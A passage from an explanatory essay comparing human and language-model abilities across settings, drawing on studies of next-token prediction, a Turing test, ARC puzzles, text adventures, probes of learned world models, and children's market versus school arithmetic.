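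The other reader replied that nobody makes a calculator read its sums off a page. A calculator would lose an arithmetic contest if it had to take part the way a person does, but people still use calculators because they are fast and accurate when someone presses the buttons. On this view, a machine should be judged by whether it can do the task reliably through an interface that suits it.

Both readers accepted that people learn language from far less data than models do, and the second suspected that the two of them would predict the same result for any experiment either could describe. They disagreed about whether the word "outperform" requires a comparison in which both sides use the same interface.

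This reverses the roles in the disagreement about GPT-3 and the mouse, because people are now the ones outside their usual environment and Connor Leahy's excuse applies to them. A score of 29% is a poor reason to think people are bad at learning language, since they never trained on tokens. But it is still a correct measure of how well they predict tokens, and anyone who needed a token predictor should choose GPT-Neo over a person.

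People care about next-token prediction mainly because it might indicate how well someone reads, writes or reasons, but it is a bad guide to those abilities when comparing a person with a model. A person could be terrible at predicting the next token and still be an excellent proofreader.

### Why models predict better than readers

The size of this gap matters to psychologists who study expectation. People read a word faster when they expect it, so these psychologists need to estimate how predictable each word is. They used to ask volunteers to complete sentences, but it would take millions of volunteers to tell which of two unlikely words, such as "banana" and "cassowary", is more predictable. Language models seemed the ideal replacement for the volunteers.

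Up to about 2022, language models that predicted text better also accounted better for reading times, which researchers measure by tracking readers' eyes or having them press a key to reveal each word. Then the relationship reversed. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that newer models find texts far more predictable than readers do and have therefore become worse models of readers. They attribute this to two kinds of memory.

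Long-term memory is what a model retains from training. After the words "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model assigns a high probability to "Tupelo", an answer many readers never knew or have forgotten. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models can also memorise a passage that appears only a few times in training. In one analysis, proper names like "Tupelo" were much more predictable to models than to readers, and the gap was larger for the larger models.

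Short-term memory is what a model keeps of the text it is currently processing. Most current models have direct access to every earlier word in a window of tens of thousands of words or more, and this access doesn't fade. When a long passage appears a second time, models give its words probabilities close to 1. People rereading the passage speed up much less than they would if they remembered it word for word. People also lose track of who did what in sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", which models handle with much less trouble.

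Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary. Most of it is correlations in reading data from newspaper articles and similar texts, which were not written to test memory. But some researchers have weakened models on purpose, and the results fit the explanation. Models trained on less text, or given poorer access to earlier words, often match human reading times better.

If models predict text better than people largely because they have read and retained so much, their advantage is mostly experience in François Chollet's sense. Human readers can also base predictions on what they have learned outside text. As Oh and Linzen mention, most people probably know that bananas are yellow from seeing them, so a fully human-like predictor might have to learn from images too.

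### The Turing test

People usually talk to a model rather than use it just to predict existing text. Alan Turing's test measures how well a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation, a format he chose to leave out physical abilities. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. An interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. In all, 126 students and 158 paid online participants played 1,023 games. An interrogator guessing at random would choose the program as the person half the time.

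The researchers told some of the models to adopt the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang, rarely wrote more than five words and didn't know much about the world. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator judged the program to be the person.

| Program | Students | Online participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
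| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, served as a check that the interrogators could spot a weak program, and they mostly could. Some of those it fooled thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

GPT-4.5 with the persona more than passed, because interrogators chose it more often than they chose the real people it was up against. Without the persona, it lost most of its games. Jones and Bergen see little point in asking whether the credit belongs to the model or to the people who wrote the prompt, since developers could train a model to behave that way all the time. That is fair if the question is whether such a system could pass for a person. But the persona's effect on the results makes the test a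 poor measure of intelligence, because GPT-4.5 presumably had the same knowledge in both conditions and won when the persona made it appear less knowledgeable.

The interrogators rarely tested for intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of their most reliable reasons for correctly judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how human a system seems. They also suggest that interrogators might be harder to fool if they were experts or had longer conversations. Five minutes of chat with untrained judges falls far short of the endless conversation that Stevan Harnad had in mind, or of Robert French's rigorous questioning. Bender and Koller's octopus might have done quite well in these games, since no one had to build a weapon out of sticks.

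### Written puzzles

Questions with definite answers are a better test of reasoning than small talk. In the first two versions of Chollet's ARC puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each grid can be written as rows of digits, so the puzzles also work as text.

*Results*, a table published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the harder second version as of November 2026. Earlier language models had failed the first version, so whatever made these puzzles hard for models wasn't a permanent limit. The scores are weaker evidence about how efficiently the model learns, because the puzzle format has been public since 2019, giving developers years to prepare.

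### Text adventures

In a text adventure, the player has to explore to find information, whereas a grid puzzle provides it all at the start. The game describes a place, the player types a command such as "take lantern" or "go north", and the game describes what happens. *EMemBench* (2026), a test of memory, uses a program called Jericho to run old text adventures. After each command, Jericho returns a description and a signal based on the score. The command, description and signal are the action, observation and reward in Legg and Hutter's formula, in an environment made entirely of text.

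*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 text adventures by Infocom, the leading publisher of such games in the 1980s. Each game can take a person more than 30 hours to finish. The models had up to 500 steps per game, could see the full history of the game, and could return to any earlier point, as people do with saved games. They had no notebook or other tools, so that the scores would reflect the model rather than the software around it. The researchers measured how many of the necessary milestones a model reached, because the games' own points often reward wandering about.

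GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, got 37.8% of the way through an average game, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 got 33.9%. With Infocom's official hint booklets, which give cryptic clues instead of plain solutions, GPT-5 reached 70.0% and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 68.0%. Much of the difficulty was evidently in working out what to do, but even with the hints, both models left nearly a third of an average game unfinished.

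Memory was another problem. As the record of a game grew past 100,000 tokens, models wrote that they had picked up things they hadn't, or walked in circles. In *Zork I*, they misremembered the room where they had dropped a matchbook. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then couldn't get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had typed on the way up.

This is compatible with the nearly perfect short-term memory that Oh and Linzen describe, because a model may have access to every word of the record without working out what the record implies. To predict a repeated passage, a model can find the earlier copy and continue it. To know where the matchbook is now, it has to find the last of several events involving the matchbook and ignore the others, and to get down the cliff it has to reverse an old list of moves.

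More recent results on *Zork I*, in which the player explores an underground labyrinth for treasure, were no better. *Playing With AI* (2026) gave several chatbots either only an instruction to play or detailed guidance from the original manual. Aiken (2026) reports in a blog post, *zork-bench*, that they averaged about 50 points out of 350. In his own test, described in the same post, most models found a couple of treasures and fewer than half the rooms in 500 turns, even though some could take notes or draw a map.

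Aiken finds this remarkable because complete solutions to *Zork* have been on the internet for decades. Some models seem to remember bits of them. In one puzzle, the player enters a room too loud to do anything in, and one model immediately typed "echo", the answer. Aiken's software can disguise the game to prevent this, for instance by replacing a jewelled egg in a tree with a pot of gold under a mushroom.

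These games are not easy for people either. When Aiken invited a group of newcomers to play for an hour, they got no further than the models, and one run by Claude Sonnet did better than they did. The event was informal, and an hour is short for a game of this length. The models played *Zork* about as well as beginners, but badly compared with someone who finishes it.

These scores are also from models that developers have since replaced. The third version of Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. Like a text adventure, it requires exploration, but it uses grids instead of prose. The table compares results on it with results on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, which requires no exploration. ARC Prize published all the results in October and November 2026.

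| Model | Puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Games (ARC-AGI-3) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.2% |

The leading models now do extremely well at both, so language models are not inherently weak at exploring. GPT-6.2 might get much further in *Zork* than GPT-5 did. The harness may explain some of the models' success. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests learning more directly with another game, which a model plays eight times for practice before two games that count.

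In the lower half of the table, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the puzzles but almost nothing on the games. GPT-Neo-125M beats every human player at predicting text, but it would be hopeless in a conversation. If a high score in one symbolic environment is such an unreliable guide to performance in another, there is even less reason to treat it as a measure of physical knowledge or bodily action. Skill with text and skill in the physical world may still go together in some systems, but finding out requires testing those systems in both settings. Researchers built ALFWorld, which pairs text games with a simulated house, for that purpose.

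## What text-trained models recover of the physical world

Written questions about objects can also test physical knowledge, without a simulated house. Kevin Lacker asked about toasters and pencils, and the psychologist Arthur Glenberg used scenarios in which someone must use an ordinary object in an unusual way. More than twenty years ago, Glenberg found that people easily chose the right object, while a computer model of language from that time did not.

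Cameron Jones was part of a team that gave the same scenarios to GPT-3, and he and Glenberg described the results in The Conversation. The analysis used the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to words, so the results didn't depend on a single answer. GPT-3 ranked a stone above a paper map for fanning coals at a barbecue, a hairpin above a warm thermos for smoothing a wrinkled skirt, and a hamburger bun above a paper sandwich wrapper for covering one's hair at work. It did better than the older model but significantly worse than people.

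In psychology, an object's affordances are the uses it offers a particular creature. Models can learn many ordinary ones, such as that chairs are for sitting on, because people write about them, as *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) notes. Glenberg and Jones argue that people can work out new affordances because they have hands, hair and clothes, whereas a model without a body can only imitate this when it has met something similar in text. GPT-3's mistakes don't quite show this, because it could have learned from text that a map is light and flat, a stone is heavy, and fanning means moving air. It may have had these facts but failed to combine them, as it did with the marble and the paper clip.

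GPT-4 answered all three questions correctly. Glenberg and Jones suggested that earlier exposure to such questions, greater size or training on images might explain the improvement, but they couldn't repeat their full analysis because GPT-4 didn't output its probabilities. They then asked which would hold water better, a cup with the bottom cut off or a lightbulb with the bottom cut off. GPT-4 chose the cup, which is wrong because water runs through a bottomless cup, while a lightbulb cut open at one end is still closed at the other.

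A fair test therefore needs new problems. *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) tested people and models on problems written from scratch, with solutions such as digging a hole with a table tennis racket. Solving them requires ignoring what the objects are normally for and looking for the properties that matter, such as flatness and hardness. GPT-3.5 did much worse than people, but GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, did about as well as people when told to reason step by step. So a system doesn't seem to need a body to find surprising uses for objects. But GPT-4o had trained on images, so its success doesn't show that text is enough.

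### Reading facts out of a model

A language model can answer wrongly because it lacks knowledge, because the prompt is misleading, or because it fails to use what it has learned. To separate these causes, researchers look inside the model. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at each layer. Researchers train a simple predictor, called a probe, to read a given fact from these numbers.

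To look for geography, for example, they run the names of thousands of places through the model and record the activations at the end of each name. Then they fit a formula such as

latitude ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where a₁ to aₙ are the activations and w₁ to wₙ are weights that make the errors small. Finally, they try the formula on places they had left out. The usual score is R², which is 1 if every prediction is exactly right and 0 if the predictions are no better than always guessing the average. The model itself doesn't change during any of this.

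A probe's high score shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but the model may not use it. A bank's computer could store every customer's postcode, from which anyone could work out the region, without using postcodes to calculate interest. Part of the score may also come from what the probe itself learned, because it was trained on the right answers. Sometimes the input also contains the answer. For example, a probe that places the University of Texas in Texas may only be detecting the name.

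To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) did this with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times during a game.

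Othello-GPT is a small model trained on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves. Each game was a list of squares, and each square was an arbitrary token, so the training data didn't state that D6 is next to D7, or that there was a board at all. This is close to the position of Bender and Koller's octopus. In new games, the model's most likely next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because another copy of the model, trained without any game that opens on the square C5 (about a quarter of all possible games), still got only 0.02% wrong.

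The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes, which use formulas like the one for latitude, misclassified at least 20% of squares. A small neural network used as a probe misclassified only 1.7%. On an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, the same kind of probe misclassified about 26%, so the probe alone does not explain the lower error rate.

Li and colleagues then changed the board that the activations represented. They picked a square, such as E6, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc there as black instead of white. They had to repeat this in several layers because later layers partly restored the old board from the record of moves. They then let the model finish its calculation and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If there were eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's eight most likely moves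 and counted how many were illegal and how many legal ones were missing.

Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the model's original predictions were scored against the altered boards. The method worked equally well for boards that can't arise in legal play, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Othello-GPT's predictions therefore depended on the board it represented.

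Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so its representation of a disc switches every turn even when the disc's colour stays the same. A linear probe trained to classify discs as "mine" or "theirs" works very well. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and reported recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method.

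These results passed a recent check that others failed. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares a probe's score with a floor, the score a simple predictor gets from the input alone. For Othello, the simple predictor labels each disc by who placed it, ignoring flips, and gets 80% of squares right. In Garg's tests, the linear black-or-white probe got only 74%, so its score is not evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear mine-or-theirs probe got 99%, compared with a floor of 81%.

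The state of an Othello board is unusually easy to recover from text because the list of moves determines it completely. But ordinary text leaves out much about the physical objects it describes, such as coconuts and mangoes.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of tens of thousands of places, people, works of art and news stories through Llama 2, a text-only model from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict locations and dates from its internal activations. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, and more complicated probes hardly improved them.

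Garg later worked out how much of each score a predictor could get from spelling alone, by counting short runs of letters in each name. This floor is surprisingly high because names contain words from local languages and sometimes the name of the state. The table gives R² for the largest Llama 2 model. The last column shows how much of the gap between the floor and a perfect score the probe closed. For world places, this is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77%.

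| What the probe predicts | R² from spelling | R² from activations | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Location of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Death dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.89 | 86% |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 54% |

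The evidence for the world map is strong, but the evidence for the New York map is weak because names that mention a borough or a street number could account for the whole score. Gurnee and Tegmark had taken the largest model's lead on New York as a hint that even bigger models might form detailed maps of single cities.

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether the map was in Llama 2 or only in the probe. If Llama 2 represented only which country each place is in, the probe could learn where the countries are from its training examples and put every French town in the middle of France. They therefore trained the probe with one country left out at a time, then used it to predict where that country's towns are. They measured the error for each town as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the town's true position than its own prediction was, which is 0.5 for random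 guesses. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. This is some evidence that Llama 2 has a map, though Gurnee and Tegmark call it weak because the model might also represent larger regions that contain several countries.

They also found individual units in the network that respond to dates. Fixing the value of one such unit in the smallest Llama 2 model changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, film or book, so the model uses at least some of its information about time.

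Locations and dates are relatively easy for a text-trained model to recover because encyclopedias state them directly. They also stay the same, whereas a world model has to predict how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore describe their maps as ingredients of a world model.

### Colours, sounds and everyday objects

Text-trained models recover a good deal of how colours relate to one another, even though text can describe colours but not show them. Li and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and others, which found that activations in BERT, an early language model, had a geometric connection to a standard three-dimensional colour space.

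Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments Across Six Modalities*, asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, tastes and other stimuli from written descriptions alone, such as colour codes. The ratings correlated with people's in all six modalities. When the researchers placed colours that the models rated as similar close together, they got the familiar colour wheel, in which violet is next to red. Violet and red light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, so the models had picked up something about human vision and not just about wavelengths, though they may have learned it from text about colour wheels.

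Models did worse when people's judgements were harder to put into words. *Does GPT-4 have common sense?*, a post on the blog xcorr, describes a test of picking the odd one out in 1,000 sets of three everyday objects. People had seen pictures of the objects, while the models got only the names. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of people 63% of the time, and GPT-3.5 55% of the time, even with a majority vote over three orderings of the objects. Guessing would score 33%, and the best possible score was about 92% because people's answers vary. Given an anchor, a banana peel and a recorder, people picked the banana peel because the other two are man-made, while GPT-4 picked the anchor because it is heavy.

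These questions have no correct answers, and an anchor really is heavier than a recorder. The test measures whether a model considers the same properties important as people do, which is different from physical knowledge. A robot that sorted objects by weight could be very good at moving them.

*Large Language Models without Grounding Recover Non-sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (Qihui Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares models with human ratings of about 4,400 words. Some ratings were non-sensory, such as how pleasant a thing is. Others covered how strongly people experience it through each sense, or how much they use a hand, foot or other part of the body when they deal with it. Models agreed with people most on the non-sensory ratings, less on the sensory ones and least on the ones about movement. Models trained on images matched people better on features related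 to vision.

This pattern fits the idea that writing contains little information about what bodies do. It doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant physical knowledge, because a model could have correct information about how much weight a ladder bears and still misjudge how much people associate ladders with their feet. Training on images also doesn't help consistently. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4, which had trained on images, had no special advantage on colours, perhaps because writers have described the similarities between colours thoroughly.

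### What blind people know about appearance

People who were born blind also learn about colour mostly from what others say. For *Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people born blind and two groups of sighted people to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed on size, shape and skin texture, but not on colour.

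Blind people did worst on colour, even though it is the easiest of these features for sighted people to put into words, as in "elephants are grey". They should have done best on it if they were simply remembering what they had heard. Their other mistakes suggest that they work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, they tended to give bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

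*Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (Kim, Bedny and colleagues, 2021) tested knowledge of objects' colours separately from understanding of how colour works. Blind people were less likely than sighted people to answer "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be more alike in colour than two cars, and gave similar explanations. Both understood that a fruit's colour depends on its kind, that a sign's colour has a function, and that a car can be almost any colour its owner likes.

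People can understand colour fairly well while knowing few facts about it. A language model probably has nearly the opposite profile, since its training text contains "yellow banana" more times than any person has encountered the phrase. A test that only counted such facts would underrate the blind participants and could easily overrate a model.

The comparison between blind people and text-only systems works best for colour, because no other sense supplies it. But blind people have handled bananas and sat in cars, so they already know what objects and surfaces are. A blind person who hears that bats have fur may know what fur feels like from stroking a cat. The studies show that language and inference can make up for much of what one missing sense would have provided, but not that they could replace all the senses at once.

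*Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) describes a workshop discussion about whether thinking requires a body. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that certain drugs temporarily paralyse patients who remain conscious and can still think. Another participant mentioned people with locked-in syndrome who have written books by blinking, but added that they had developed their abilities through earlier interaction with the world. A person may thus need a body to learn some things but not to think about them afterwards, whereas a text-only system has never had a body to learn with.

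### Good routes from an incoherent map

A model can do a task very well without the coherent map the task seems to require. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on directions for trips between real intersections in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". The models never saw a map. One data set used the shortest routes, another varied the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third used random wandering.

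By the usual standards, the model trained on the shortest routes had learned the map. It found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, its next turn was almost always legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to explain why legal moves are weak evidence. Players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and may choose any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns hardly ever fill up.

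They therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, the same turns are possible from then on. Their compression test checks whether a model treats the two routes alike. Their distinction test uses routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the model accepts continuations that are possible in one but not the other. A perfect map would score 1 on both tests.

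| Training routes | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The researchers also drew the map implied by the wandering model's routes. It contained streets in physically impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Adding random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to Manhattan, so random errors alone did not explain the model's map.

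This matters when a driver has to leave the planned route. The researchers gave each model a fixed chance, at every step, of being forced to take the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. With a 1% chance, the shortest-route model's share of valid trips fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. The wandering model still completed 93% of trips with a 50% chance.

A probe could read the location from the model's activations, but the model didn't consistently use it to determine which turns were possible. Connor Leahy's excuse explains only part of this failure. A collection of shortest routes contains almost nothing about what to do after a wrong turn, but the model trained on wandering routes had seen every sort of detour and still failed the compression test half the time.

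Vafa and colleagues found something similar in general-purpose language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated when the clues fixed the arrangement. But when different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible, and its compression score was 0.21.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law.

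They trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999. Then they trained it a little further on a new task, which was to give the force on each planet. Newton's law for this is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had already represented the quantities in this law, it should have needed few examples. Its predictions were poor, even for our own solar system. The researchers then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and found a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law.

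The comparison somewhat favors the critics. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the orbits may have contained very little information about m₁, which the comparison model was given. This can't fully explain the poor result, because m₁ is constant along any one orbit and the model being tested could still have learned how the force changes with distance.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a more general test, which they call an inductive bias probe. They gave a model many small new tasks and looked at how it extended a few examples to new cases, whereas an ordinary probe examines the model's activations. For Othello, they labelled every possible board 0 or 1 at random and trained the model on a few labelled games. They then checked whether the model gave the same label to games that reached the same board, and whether it gave different labels often enough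 to games that reached different boards.

| Transformer model | Same board, same label | Different boards, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello first | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| No earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 |

A score of 1 is perfect, so training on Othello had not helped this type of model use the board in new tasks. Other types improved on the first measure but often got worse on the second. When the researchers trained a model to output the board directly, it frequently got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. Its original training had only required it to predict legal moves, and it had learned enough about the board to do so.

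This is consistent with the experiment in which Li and colleagues changed a disc, because a model can use its representation of the board to choose its next move without relying on it to learn something else. Anyone who claims that prediction produces a world model should therefore say which tasks that world model is supposed to help with.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, partly reversed the result on orbits. It reports that the same general kind of model can learn either Kepler's description or Newton's, depending on how it is trained. The researchers had the model predict positions as continuous quantities, whereas Vafa and colleagues had divided space into thousands of bins, and they added some noise to the past positions. With a long record of those positions, the model could work out the shape of the whole orbit, and it fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. With only the last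 few positions, it came to represent Newton's forces. A short record gives little besides the planet's current position and speed, and predicting the next position from those requires the acceleration.

Learning by prediction therefore did not make the earlier failure inevitable. But the researchers knew which law they were looking for when they shortened the record, and nobody has a comparable method for everything that ordinary text describes.

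## Experiments that move one person or system between settings

The models that learned Kepler's and Newton's accounts of an orbit were separate and trained in different ways. To find out how much an ability depends on its setting, researchers have to keep one person or system unchanged and vary only the setting or form of the problem. This design addresses whether to measure intelligence relative to an environment more directly than any other, because it gives two scores for the same individual. If the scores agree, the choice of environment hardly matters, but if they differ widely, a score from one setting is misleading about performance in the other.

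But a fall in the score may only mean that the new setting is harder. Swimmers are slower in the sea than in a pool, for example, but the fastest in the pool may still be the fastest in the sea. A change in the order is more of a problem for anyone who wants a single scale. In the toy example, agent A led in the text environment and agent B led in the physical one. To look for such a change, a study needs to test at least two groups with different experience, each in both settings.

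### Sums at the stall and on paper

*Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (1985) describes the classic experiment, which Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann ran in Recife, Brazil. They went as customers to five children, aged 9 to 15, who were selling goods such as coconuts, and asked what various purchases would cost and how much change was due. The children got 98% of the answers right. Later the researchers gave the same children paper and pencil and problems with the same or similar numbers. The children solved 74% of the problems that came with a short story, but only 37% of the bare sums.

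One 12-year-old sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. When a customer asked for four, he said that three would be 105, added 30 to get 135, and arrived at 140. When he worked out 35 × 4 on paper, he multiplied 4 by 5 to get 20 and carried the 2. Then he added the 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 4, and wrote 200. At the stall, knowing the prices helped him avoid such errors, since a vendor who knows that three coconuts cost 105 is unlikely to ask 200 for four.

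Five children is a very small sample. A child who kept giving the wrong change probably wouldn't last long at a stall, so the 98% may partly reflect which children stay in the trade. *Candy Selling and Math Learning* (1988), by the psychologist Geoffrey Saxe, reports that street and school arithmetic sometimes mix. Candy sellers used their street methods on school problems, and sellers who had been to school used limited parts of school mathematics in their work.

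### Market children and schoolchildren in India

Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale and added the opposite move, from school to market. They tested 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, most of whom also attended school, and 471 children from nearby schools who had no experience of selling.

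In Kolkata, researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities of goods from 201 children. A customer might buy 800 g of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kg of onions at 15, for a total of 16 + 21 = 37 rupees, and pay with a 200-rupee note, so the child had to give 163 rupees in change. Between 95% and 98% of the children got each purchase right by their second try, mostly in their heads. The researchers then revealed who they were and gave the children a standard Indian school test. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit, although only 13% had left school before the end of the grade that teaches division. When the researchers read similar division problems aloud, only 3% of the children solved one, so writing wasn't the obstacle.

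The table combines two rounds of tests in Delhi. The schoolchildren sold goods in a pretend market.

| Task | Market children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales; paper and unlimited time for schoolchildren | 96%, 99%, 97% | 63%, 51%, 69% |
| Sales in a later round; time limit and no paper for schoolchildren | 85% | 10% |
| Imaginary sales, paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
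| Subtraction and division read aloud, paper allowed | 45% | 59% |
| Story about a boy buying two vegetables, no paper | 36% | 1% |

The schoolchildren do better on bare sums, and the market children do far better on the shopping story. If bare sums get weight w and the story gets 1 − w, the market children's total is 0.45w + 0.36(1 − w) and the schoolchildren's is 0.59w + 0.01(1 − w). The schoolchildren come out ahead only when w is above about 0.71. The researchers didn't match the two tasks for difficulty, so the exact figure means little, but the choice of weights can decide which group looks better at arithmetic.

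The paper's title is too strong, however. Given paper and plenty of time, the schoolchildren solved 96% of the imaginary sales, more than the market children did, so their school arithmetic did transfer to problems about shopping. But it was too slow and laborious for a real stall. On average, they wrote down 102 numbers each, and some turned a multiplication such as 24 × 8 into a long addition.

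The stall and the school test also differ in the operations they require, not only in setting. Vendors mostly multiply, add and subtract, while the school test requires long division. Banerjee and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving children addition and multiplication problems with the same numbers, either bare or tied to a concrete situation. The market children got 72% right with a concrete situation and 64% without one, while the schoolchildren got 73% with one and 78% without. The reversal remains, but the differences of 8 and 5 percentage points are much smaller than the gap between 97% and 15%.

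Most of the market children's failure at school sums looks like a missing skill. The researchers tried to remove several obstacles that might have been hiding an ability, as the flat strings hid what Frans de Waal's gibbons could do. Paying some children for correct answers made no detectable difference. The researchers also encouraged some children, or began with market problems to put them at ease. These children reported somewhat less stress, though only one of the three reductions was statistically clear, and their subtraction was no better. Suggesting that children imagine a concrete situation didn't help either. The researchers think that when a problem looks like school, the market children switch to written methods they never mastered.

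The children had good methods of their own for working out the prices of goods from their stalls. Many described rounding to a nearby ten, which turns 11 × 43 into (10 × 43) + 43. The written methods taught in school rely on the same structure of tens, but the children didn't connect the two.

Familiarity mattered even within market arithmetic. When the Delhi researchers described an imaginary sale of the child's own goods at the usual price, 96% of the children got it right. This fell to 88% with a new price, 69% with a second item, and 61% with an unfamiliar way of pricing, such as by the piece instead of by the kilogram. Most still succeeded, so they weren't just reciting prices. Some of the drop came from having more steps to do and more numbers to remember.

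The study shows that anyone using the school test alone would badly misjudge what these children can do with numbers. It doesn't show that working in a market causes good mental arithmetic, although that is the obvious guess, because the children were not randomly assigned to markets or classrooms. The Delhi schoolchildren were on average a full grade ahead of the market children, and families that send a child to work differ from other families in many ways.

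### Experts at the racetrack

The psychologist Stephen Ceci and the sociologist Jeffrey Liker compared a real-world skill with an IQ score, which many people regard as the best available measure of intelligence in general. For *A Day at the Races* (1986), they recruited 30 men who had been going to the races for years. The men studied the published facts about each horse in 10 real races and predicted the betting odds at the start. (Predicting the winner would have depended partly on luck.) They also judged 50 made-up races, which let Ceci and Liker work out how each man combined the facts.

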